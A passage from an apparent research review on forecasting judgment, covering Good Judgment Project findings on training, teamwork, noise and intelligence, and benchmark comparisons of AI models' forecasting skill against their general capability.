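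In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasts that used comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, where lower is better, and those that used the next-best principle averaged 0.26. The political principles (K, N and W) showed no link with accuracy. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier to forecast.

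Base rates can also mislead. One question was whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011.

The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone, but one surprise doesn't discredit the method.

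### Working in teams

Teamwork helped more than training did. The table gives average scores for forecasts from the middle two weeks that each question was open, counting only questions open for at least a month.

| Way of working | Year 1, no training | Year 1, probability training | Year 2, no training | Year 2, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 | – | – |
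| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

People who could see other forecasts but not discuss them did better than those who worked alone, but not as well as teams. Discussion therefore seems to have helped beyond letting people know the average opinion. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. Team members had also received extra instruction in how to work together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being in a team from that of the instruction.

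Adding training to teamwork didn't always improve on teamwork alone. In the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week of a question (0.40 against 0.38) and no better in the last week (0.16 for both).

The elite teams scored 0.19 in the middle period, far better than anyone else. But the researchers picked their members for past accuracy and put all of them in elite teams, so there were no equally good forecasters outside to compare them with. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that for two years in a row their scores did not fall back towards the average, as lucky winners' scores would. Mellers and colleagues therefore suspected that working together had improved their skill. The result is good evidence that the superforecasters were skilled, but not that grouping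 them made them so. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams.

### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can get a better Brier score by knowing more or by making better use of what they know, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between the two. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates them. It illustrates the model with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads.

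Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that two fair coin tosses both land heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary because of *information*, so they tend to be higher when both tosses do land heads. *Bias* is a systematic error in one direction. Someone who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 36% before seeing any toss.

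*Noise* is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a forecaster is predicting whether two coin tosses both land heads. They see the first toss and an unrelated toss that they mistake for the second. They say 100% if both tosses they see are heads and 0% otherwise, and they are wrong a quarter of the time. Their Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, is 0.25, and their refinement is 0.021. A forecaster who saw only the first toss would have a Brier score of 0.125 and a refinement of 0.0625. Ignoring the unrelated toss halves the Brier score and triples refinement without any new knowledge.

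Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and refinement in the tournament. As in the coin example, the trained forecasters may have improved on both just by no longer reacting to things that didn't matter, without learning more about the world.

In the full model, each event depends on a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of all relevant signals, including those that nobody has seen yet. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1 and a mean that matches the base rate. A forecaster's impression of the evidence is another normally distributed quantity, Z. Then

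bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*.

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together, so information runs from 0 for complete ignorance to 1 for omniscience.

The next step turns the impression into a probability. If Z had no bias or noise, a forecaster who knew Z would expect Z\* to be near it, with a remaining variance of 1 − information. The chance that Z\* is above zero would then be

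Φ(Z / √(1 − information)),

where Φ is the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. The model assumes that forecasters use this formula even when their impressions are biased and noisy, because they don't realise it. Without that assumption the forecasts would not reveal either fault, since forecasters who knew about their errors would already have corrected them.

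Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to pairs of groups, using forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. They then calculated how much the untreated group's expected Brier score would fall if its bias, information and noise changed, one after another, to match the treated group's.

The size of each contribution depends on the order of the changes. Forecasters with no information and so much noise that they say 0% or 100% at random would have a Brier score of 0.5. Giving them perfect information first would not improve the score, because their forecasts would still be random, and removing the noise would then lower it to 0. Removing the noise first would lower the score to 0.25, and perfect information would then lower it to 0. Satopää and colleagues therefore averaged each contribution over all six possible orders, which game theory calls the Shapley value. The table shows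 each contribution as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

| Treatment | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Elite teams instead of ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

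Noise reduction accounts for almost 90% of the gain from training people who worked alone, and for about half of the gain from elite teams. INSEAD Knowledge's *The secret ingredients of superforecasting* attributes half of the gain from the project's methods in general to noise reduction, as a rule of thumb, but that is too low for training. Among people working alone, estimated information was 0.34 with or without training, while noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70 with training. Bias also barely changed, so the 90% figure hardly depends on the order of the calculation.

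The result was a surprise because the project had designed the training to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. A forecaster who understands that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1, is less likely to choose between them arbitrarily.

In this model, however, "noise" includes overconfidence, because forecasts that are too extreme in both directions have no consistent direction of error. A lesson that only taught people to avoid extreme forecasts would therefore count as reducing noise, although simple recalibration could do the same. The improvement in refinement suggests that training did more than make forecasts less extreme.

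The noise term could also absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out. To check, Satopää and colleagues asked people to predict how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some people saw extra rounds, some saw a record with random errors, and some saw a record with errors that always made the programs look less cooperative. The model correctly detected each change. This is reassuring, but real politics may violate the model's assumptions in ways that a simple game doesn't.

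### Effort, selection and dropout

Training may have worked partly by making people try harder. The untrained group had no lesson, and trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often in every year. In the first year they made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained forecasters, and in the third year 4.27 compared with 1.90. But they don't seem to have spent more time overall. In the fourth year, trained forecasters averaged 3.7 hours a week and untrained ones 4.1, and the difference was not significant.

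Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early and how often people forecast, and training still had a significant effect. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) concludes that training improved accuracy both directly and through extra updating. The adjustment is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who update often may differ in other ways. Adjusting may also understate the benefit of training, since later modules explicitly taught people to update.

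A dull lesson of the same length would have been a better control. The closest thing to that was scenario training, and Mellers and colleagues found that probability training beat it in the first year. But among people who worked individually and answered more than 30 questions, the two kinds of training worked equally well. So the evidence that training helped is stronger than the evidence that any particular content did.

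The volunteers weren't typical either. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and they had chosen to spend their free time forecasting. People with less interest might ignore the training. Within this group, the benefit didn't depend much on ability. In the first year, more able forecasters benefited slightly less, and in the other three years the researchers found no significant difference.

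Only 7% of participants dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second, too few to explain the results easily. But the analysis of all four years left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, and the trained groups that remained were smaller than the untrained ones in three of the four years. If the lesson drove away less committed people, the remaining trained forecasters would have been more committed than the untrained ones, and the effect of training would look too large.

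### The comparison with intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. If true, this would mean good judgment can outweigh a large advantage in information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) calls the 30% claim a common misconception.

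The main evidence is a study in which Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market inside the intelligence community. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment, put the project's advantage at 34.7% over 139 questions.

But that figure comes from the project's best formula for combining forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts were market prices. When the project's volunteers also traded on a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. So much of the advantage probably came from the formula.

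The formula also mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no data directly compare superforecasters with analysts. They add that a market of superforecasters did about as well as the formula in the following year, which suggests that such a market would have beaten the analysts' market. This inference is reasonable, but it combines results from two years with different questions. It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields, so the comparison can't show how much secret information good judgment can make up for.

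### Transfer to other tasks

The tournament's questions covered subjects as different as bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. A general lesson improved forecasts across this range, so people could apply it to subjects it hadn't covered. But AI Impacts points out that the questions were mostly about geopolitics and extended a few years ahead at most. The results don't show whether trained forecasters also became better at medical diagnosis or choosing investments.

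Calibration training is narrower. In one experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions, said how confident they were, and received feedback after every 200 questions. Most began poorly calibrated, and all of them improved substantially. The training ran for eleven sessions, but all the improvement came between the first and second rounds of feedback.

Some companies have used such training at work. Geologists at Shell had been giving sites a 40% chance of producing oil when fewer than 20% of those sites did. The company had them practise on its past cases, and afterwards about 30% of the sites they rated at 30% produced oil. This shows that practice helps with new cases of the same task.

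A test by Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who sells calibration training, comes closer to showing transfer. In 1997 he trained 16 analysts at an IT research firm and then asked them how confident they were in 20 predictions about the industry. Their confidence closely matched the results five months later, while 16 untrained clients of the firm were very overconfident. However, Hubbard didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the analysts studied the industry for a living.

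Debiasing training, which targets particular errors of reasoning, has had mixed results. Telling people about a bias does little. Teaching them a procedure, such as looking for reasons their first answer might be wrong, works better. Larrick and colleagues found in 1990 that lessons in weighing costs and benefits improved the judgments of both educated and uneducated people. University statistics courses have also improved reasoning about probability. In one study of such courses, students with higher admission test scores improved only slightly more than others (the correlation between scores and improvement was 0.16). These trials suggest that people can apply a procedure to new subjects where it is plainly relevant, but there is much less evidence that training improves judgment in general.

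### What changed in the trained forecasters

The volunteers took intelligence tests only before the training, so the experiment doesn't directly show that their intelligence stayed the same. But it would be surprising if a 45-minute lesson had raised it.

The remaining explanation is that people changed how they used what they already knew. The fall in noise suggests that they applied similar standards to similar questions, turned their hunches into numbers more consistently and reacted less to irrelevant news.

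The training results are therefore good evidence for the modest claim that people's judgment can improve while their raw ability stays the same. The teamwork results are weaker evidence, because team members also gave each other information. Part of their gain came from better research, which a forecaster working alone could also have done.

The trials don't establish the strongest claim, that judgment can improve with no effect on other abilities. The researchers measured forecasting but didn't test whether the lesson also made people better at running a company or planning a crime. A habit of checking base rates would probably help with both.

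Reducing noise also improves forecasts only up to a point. In the coin game, a forecaster who ignores the irrelevant toss still can't score better than 0.125 without seeing the second toss. In the tournament, training improved the scores of people working alone by about 7%, by the model's estimates, while superforecasters were 47% better than untrained individuals. Closing the rest of that gap would take more information, less bias and even less noise.

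In the trial by Liptay and colleagues, forecasting advice improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about 9%, close to the improvement people got from training. The cause may be different, though. People's forecasts are noisy partly because they struggle to turn hunches into numbers, and a language model may make other mistakes.

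## Studies of who forecasts well: intelligence, open-mindedness and effort

Training accounts for only a small part of the difference between good and bad forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, so psychologists have also looked at what the good ones have in common. Separating judgment from capability would look more promising if accuracy depended on habits that people of any intelligence can have than if it depended almost entirely on intelligence, which would leave little for a separate skill of judgment to explain.

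### Correlations with accuracy

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. The tests they had taken beforehand covered:

- **Fluid intelligence**, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The main test was a set of 12 visual puzzles from Raven's matrices, in which people have to work out a pattern.
- **Cognitive reflection**, the ability to reject an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. One item asks whether roses must be flowers, given that all flowers have petals and roses have petals. (Roses are flowers, but it doesn't follow.)
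- **Political knowledge**, such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute.
- **Active open-mindedness**, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise it. People rated how far they agreed with seven statements.

The volunteers chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each person's Brier score with other people's scores on the same question. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate.

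| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Cognitive reflection (two tests) | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Preferring many small ideas to one big theory | 0.09 |
| Being comfortable without a quick conclusion | 0.03 |

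Squaring the correlations shows that scores on Raven's matrices account for about 5% of the variation in accuracy, and active open-mindedness for 1%. The link with intelligence is modest, but *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence also consistently predicted accuracy in a later tournament.

### Open-mindedness with intelligence held constant

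Open-minded people also did slightly better on the intelligence tests, which might explain why they forecast better. The partial correlation estimates what remains among people with equal test scores. If a stands for accuracy, o for open-mindedness and i for intelligence, it is

(r_ao − r_ai × r_oi) / √((1 − r_ai²)(1 − r_oi²)).

Open-mindedness had a correlation of 0.10 with Raven's matrices, so the result is

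(0.10 − 0.23 × 0.10) / √((1 − 0.23²)(1 − 0.10²)) ≈ 0.08.

Using the second cognitive reflection test instead gives 0.07. Most of the link survives, but there was little of it to begin with.

The researchers also ran a regression that held political knowledge, training and teamwork constant. Intelligence and political knowledge still predicted accuracy, but open-mindedness was no longer a statistically significant predictor. In a more elaborate model that included updating and time spent, it was just significant (p = 0.03). Whether open-mindedness predicts accuracy independently of the other factors therefore depends on the choice of model.

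Crude measurement may partly explain the weak correlation between open-mindedness and accuracy. Seven self-ratings can't measure a disposition precisely, and people may overrate their own open-mindedness. Correcting for random error in the tests and the accuracy scores raises the correlation for open-mindedness from 0.10 to about 0.13, and the one for Raven's matrices from 0.23 to about 0.29. The correction doesn't account for people overrating themselves.

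### Updating

People who updated their forecasts more often were much more accurate, partly because they had newer information. Someone who forecasts an election in January and never returns will usually do worse than someone who revises the forecast the day before the vote. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared from their model, while the other effects remained strong. Much of the 0.49 seems to reflect keeping up with the news, which is closer to research than to judgment.

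Frequent updating may still be a sign of good judgment. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's early forecasts with the median of other people's recent forecasts on the same question. People who went on to make more forecasts per question did slightly better (an average correlation of 0.09), as did people who changed their forecasts by smaller amounts (0.13). These correlations are small, but a single outcome depends so heavily on luck that even past accuracy had a correlation of only 0.13. They also aren't adjusted for intelligence or knowledge, which may be why they differ from the earlier result.

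Forecasters who make small updates might be more accurate because large updates are often overreactions. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 70% after one headline and back after the next is adding noise. But someone who starts out knowing more also needs fewer large corrections, so making smaller updates wouldn't necessarily help forecasters who know less.

### Why past accuracy predicts best

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* found that intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with forecasting accuracy. Updating and time spent had a correlation of 0.54. All the factors combined, including training and teamwork, had a correlation of 0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy. That figure would be lower for new forecasters because the researchers fitted and tested the model on the same people.

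Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any of these measures alone. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between 990 forecasters' scores in one season and the next. The size of people's updates had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy, and the number of forecasts they made per question had a correlation of 0.52. The scores gave extra weight to people who answered more questions, so some of the 0.70 may only show that people who answered many questions in one season did so again in the next. But Kokotajlo reports a similar correlation of 0.65 between years across all the project's forecasters.

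Differences between forecasters also showed up early. After 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, on average, for the rest of the two years.

Past accuracy predicts future accuracy well because it comes from the same task and reflects everything that helps with it, including intelligence, knowledge, interest and free time. A personality scale measures at most one of these and relies on self-report. Updating predicts accuracy better than a personality scale because it is observed behaviour, but less well than past accuracy because it is only part of the task.

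For the same reason, past accuracy helps predict who will forecast well but offers little guidance on how to improve. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed more than 40 measures of forecasting skill and ranked past accuracy first, roughly followed by agreement with other forecasters, behaviour, dispositions and expertise. They stress that these relationships are correlational, which makes them more useful for selecting forecasters than for helping forecasters improve.

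Popular accounts of superforecasters tend to make stronger claims. Tetlock has written that commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, which he calls "perpetual beta", predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo could not find data behind this claim or a definition that would let anyone measure the trait. Even if the claim is right, instilling the trait in someone might not make them more accurate. People may update often because they enjoy forecasting, and they may enjoy it because they are good at it.

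### How selection hides the role of intelligence

The volunteers scored well on tests of reasoning. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the original cognitive reflection test, close to the 2.18 averaged by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On Raven's matrices they averaged 8.56 out of 12, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto.

When everyone in a sample is able, differences in ability account for less of the variation in performance. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but much less in a comparison of professional players, who are nearly all tall. If a correlation is r in the whole population, and the sample's test scores are only u times as spread out, the correlation in the sample should be about

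ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the true correlation were 0.4 and the volunteers' intelligence scores had half the usual spread, the expected correlation in the tournament would be 0.21, close to what the researchers observed. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that intelligence could matter considerably more in the general population than in the tournament. The same may be true of open-mindedness, since the volunteers rated themselves 5.9 out of 7 on average.

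Superforecasters are even harder to learn from, because the project selected them for accuracy. If intelligence and effort both improve accuracy, someone with modest test scores would have to work unusually hard to reach the top 2%, while someone with high scores could get there with less work. Test scores might therefore do little to predict which superforecasters were most accurate, even though intelligence had helped them qualify.

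The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions, but they may have picked up these habits from each other. A list of superforecasters' shared traits may therefore mix the causes of their success with its effects.

### What forecasters' explanations reveal

Written explanations show how people reason more directly than questionnaires do. The tournament's forecasters wrote 424,764 of them, though more than 37,000 consisted only of the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast". Karvetski and colleagues analysed 55,463, using the first explanation each person gave for a yes-or-no question and excluding any shorter than ten words.

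The researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rate every explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 reasoning patterns. They then used a statistical procedure to weight the patterns to predict accuracy, and tested the weights on separate data. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Averaged over a season, the score correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy, compared with 0.39 for older methods of text analysis.

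Accurate forecasters tended to give probabilities that matched their explanations, cite specific facts and consider how much time was left. Less accurate ones more often oversimplified, relied on gut feeling, looked only for supporting evidence or ignored similar past cases. Forecasters discussed causes in 77% of their explanations and used statistics in 19%.

Active open-mindedness, one of the 60 patterns, had a weight of only 0.003 in the model of forecasters' accuracy, compared with 0.046 for a match between forecast and explanation and −0.036 for oversimplifying. Open-mindedness could still matter, because the procedure gives little weight to a pattern that overlaps with others, and an open-minded forecaster would also be less likely to oversimplify or to look only for supporting evidence.

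Some of the patterns reflect forecasters' circumstances more than their reasoning. Agreeing with a teammate was among the strongest signs of accuracy, but only people in teams could do this, and teams were more accurate anyway.

GPT-4o might also have given better ratings to explanations that proved right because its training data included how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out. To check, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to a newer experiment whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the training data ended. The correlation with accuracy across 2,221 forecasters was 0.46, so training data that included the outcomes can't explain most of the result.

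The scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than at picking out the best. In the original tournament, human readers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, while GPT-4o's combined score reached 0.23 on the same explanations. Readers favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In the newer experiment, readers were slightly better than the combined score at judging single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse at judging forecasters overall.

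People can also adopt better reasoning patterns without forecasting better. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers randomly assigned to probability training with 199 who received none. The trained forecasters used more statistics and facts, as they had been taught to, but were no more accurate. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, and training did improve accuracy in the tournament as a whole. Still, a reasoning pattern that correlates with accuracy may not produce it. Forecasters may also write down a respectable argument for a number they reached in some other way.

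### A separate skill, or effort and ability?

There is a reasonable case that judgment is partly independent of intelligence. Differences in accuracy were stable over hundreds of questions, so luck can't explain most of them, and intelligence tests accounted for less than a tenth of them even after the correction for unreliable measurement. The link also weakened as the tournament went on. Raven's matrices had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50, which suggests that practice can partly make up for lower ability. (The questions differed, though, so practice may not be the only reason.)

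It is harder to show that the part of forecasting skill independent of intelligence is a disposition such as open-mindedness. The best-supported alternatives are effort, knowledge and teamwork. Effort is distinct from intelligence, since the number of forecasts per question had a correlation of only 0.17 with scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. But someone who works harder at forecasting might also do better at many other tasks by working harder at them, so an improvement from effort wouldn't necessarily be specific to judgment.

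On balance, the evidence suggests that good judgment is somewhat independent of intelligence. Among able people, forecasting accuracy depends on much more than intelligence, but a large part of the difference seems to come from how much work they do and how current their information is. These studies are also a poor guide to AI models, which differ far more in capability than the volunteers did in intelligence.

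## Comparisons across AI models: does judgment rise with capability?

A link between capability and forecasting is easier to detect when the models compared vary widely in capability. In 2024, Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, which tests how well models forecast real future events. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, tended to make smaller forecast errors (the correlation between rating and error was −0.68). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, concluded that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters.

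A correlation of −0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy. Some of the rest could come from a separate skill of judgment, but some must come from luck, because every real question has only one outcome.

### Forecasting simulated worlds

ForecastBench-Sim, the benchmark of simulated worlds that Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, removes most of that luck. It uses three programs. Micropolis, the open-source version of the game SimCity, ran 15 cities without a mayor. FreeCiv is a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations settle land, trade and fight. Starsim simulates an epidemic among 5,000 people.

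About 1,000 runs from each starting point give quite precise estimates of the true probabilities. If one civilisation captured a city from another in 300 of the runs, the true probability was about 30%, give or take 3 percentage points. A model's forecast of 50% would then have an excess Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04.

The 24 models' ECI scores ranged from 130.5 (Llama 4 Scout) to 162.5 (Claude Fable). A positive correlation in the table means that models with higher scores tended to forecast better.

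| Simulation | Questions | Correlation with the ECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Quantities, such as population | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| City | Events of middling probability | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| City | Rare events | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| Epidemic | Infections without vaccination | 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Epidemic | Infections after vaccination | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Strategy game | Quantities | 0.59 | 0.22 to 0.82 |
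| Strategy game | Events, after learning one new fact | 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.65 |
| Strategy game | Rare events | 0.34 | −0.09 to 0.67 |
| Strategy game | Events of middling probability | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |

Lee and colleagues combined the nine sets of scores into one estimate of each model's skill. They took the logarithm of each score, to put sets with large and small errors on the same scale, and treated the result as the question set's difficulty minus the model's skill. The combined estimate correlates with the ECI at 0.86 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93). This is higher than for any single set, partly because combining the sets cancels some noise. The least skilled model's scores were typically about 2.4 times as high as the most skilled model's, where higher scores are worse.

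The overall ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of worlds. When the researchers split the worlds at random into two halves and estimated skill from each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.94. The position of any single model is less certain, since changes to the prompt in the city simulation moved some models up to 13 places.

Some of the models' error was unavoidable, because they worked from a written report while the runs started from the complete saved state. But they could have done better from the report. In the epidemic without vaccination, textbook equations that used only numbers from the report beat 17 of the 24 models.

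### What remains after adjusting for capability

A correlation of 0.86 means that general capability leaves about a quarter of the variation in skill unexplained. To test whether the rest reflects a forecasting skill, Lee and colleagues compared their results with three leaderboards of real-world forecasting: ForecastBench; FutureEval, from the forecasting platform Metaculus; and Prophet Arena, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. They used partial correlations to hold the ECI constant.

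ForecastBench shows how this works. Across the 17 models with scores on both benchmarks, the simulation scores had a correlation of 0.37 with ForecastBench and 0.79 with the ECI, and the ECI had a correlation of 0.62 with ForecastBench. If the ECI were the only thing linking the two benchmarks, they should correlate at about 0.79 × 0.62 = 0.49. They agreed less than that, so the partial correlation is negative:

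(0.37 − 0.79 × 0.62) / √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.62²)) ≈ −0.25.

| Leaderboard | Models | Correlation with simulation scores | After adjusting for the ECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 0.88 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.67 | −0.47 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.49 |

Every interval includes zero, and the one for Prophet Arena is very wide because it is based on only nine models. ForecastBench may be the outlier, since it also agrees less with the other two leaderboards than they do with each other. Six of the eight most capable models had no ForecastBench score, which narrows the range of ability and weakens correlations, as it did among the tournament's volunteers. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because among the 14 models that both FutureEval and ForecastBench cover, the simulation scores still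 had a correlation of 0.85 with FutureEval and only 0.46 with ForecastBench.

A separate forecasting skill should also make models' scores correlate across the three simulations, which have little in common except the need to weigh evidence. The unadjusted correlations were 0.68 to 0.82. Adjusting for the ECI reduced them to between 0.14 and 0.43, and every interval again included zero. General capability therefore accounted for most of the correlation between the simulations.

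OpenAI's o3 is an exception that is hard to interpret. Its ECI of 147 is 15 points below Claude Fable's, but its estimated skill was almost the same, and it also did well on ForecastBench. This may just be because o3 reasoned for longer. The researchers requested each model's lowest reasoning level where they could, but those levels differed. In the epidemic simulation, o3 averaged 2,112 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, compared with 424 for Claude Fable and none for GPT-5. A similar model, o4-mini, had the second-highest ForecastBench score of the 17 models but was below average in the simulations.

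Knowledge of a particular game can also look like judgment. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 statements about how Micropolis works. Among models with equal ECI, those with higher test scores tended to give better forecasts for city events of moderate probability (partial correlation 0.59), but only slightly better forecasts for rare events (0.12).

The ECI is also an imperfect measure of capability, so adjusting for it removes only part of capability's influence. Suppose two forecasting benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with true capability and nothing else in common, while the ECI has a correlation of 0.95 with true capability. The benchmarks would then correlate at 0.81 with each other and at 0.855 with the ECI, and the partial correlation would be

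(0.81 − 0.855²) / (1 − 0.855²) ≈ 0.29.

So a modest positive remainder is likely even if forecasting requires no skill of its own. The estimates for FutureEval and Prophet Arena are higher, but their intervals are wide enough to include a remainder that small.

### Growth that may suddenly stop

An average over many questions can hide a type of question on which more capable models do worse. For example, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) report in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models do worse on long-range forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse.

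Twenty-eight models forecast quantities in the strategy game FreeCiv, such as a civilisation's treasury, territory and population. Accuracy 30 turns ahead correlated at 0.67 with the ECI, an index of model capability. At 210 turns ahead the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), so the more capable models tended to do worse.

The models gave five percentiles for each quantity, and the scoring rule penalizes each percentile according to its distance from the result. A 90th percentile of 1,000 means that the model assigns a 90% chance to a result of 1,000 or less. If the result is 100 above that figure, the penalty is 0.9 × 100 = 90, and if it is 100 below, the penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The average of such penalties over all percentiles is proportional to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. Lower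 scores are better.

A Brier score can't exceed 1, but the penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high has no upper limit, because it is a tenth of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Something that doubles every 10 days would grow about two-million-fold in 210 days if nothing stopped it. A model that extrapolates this growth will give a huge 90th percentile and receive a large penalty if the growth stops, while a weaker model that misses the pattern will avoid that penalty.

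The results fit that explanation. For the four FreeCiv quantities that often fall, more capable models gave better 90th percentiles at short range (a correlation of 0.78) and worse ones at long range (−0.57). The accuracy of their 10th percentiles was only weakly related to capability at either range.

To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until an intervention slows their spread. The models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.62 with the ECI. When the series instead grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, and it remained positive when the drop was permanent, so a crash alone doesn't produce the negative correlation. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth without a break in the trend, so they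 haven't shown directly that the break is necessary, although it is hard to see why extending a trend would reduce accuracy if the trend continued.

More capable models were not overconfident in the usual sense, since they gave wider ranges and more of the outcomes were below their 90th percentiles, as they should be. For the FreeCiv quantities that often decrease, only 61% of outcomes at the longest forecast horizon were below the average model's 90th percentile, rather than the expected 90%. Most models usually underestimated growth. The more capable ones did so less often, but their overestimates were larger.

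Forecasts of measles in American states show the same pattern. At 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, but worse CRPS. Since CRPS adds up the Brier score over all thresholds, the reversal must come mainly from thresholds above nearly all actual outcomes. o4-mini's average error exceeded 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for three older Mistral models. A simple upper limit on the forecasts might have prevented the worst errors, but a model given only unlabelled numbers has no obvious limit to apply.

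### Model size, post-training and real data

Capable models differ from weaker ones in size, training data and much else. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each before and after post-training. They had each of the four versions continue 100 new epidemic series and 100 straight-line series without a crash. The table shows the median CRPS 210 days ahead.

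| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after post-training | 23,000 | 5.4 |

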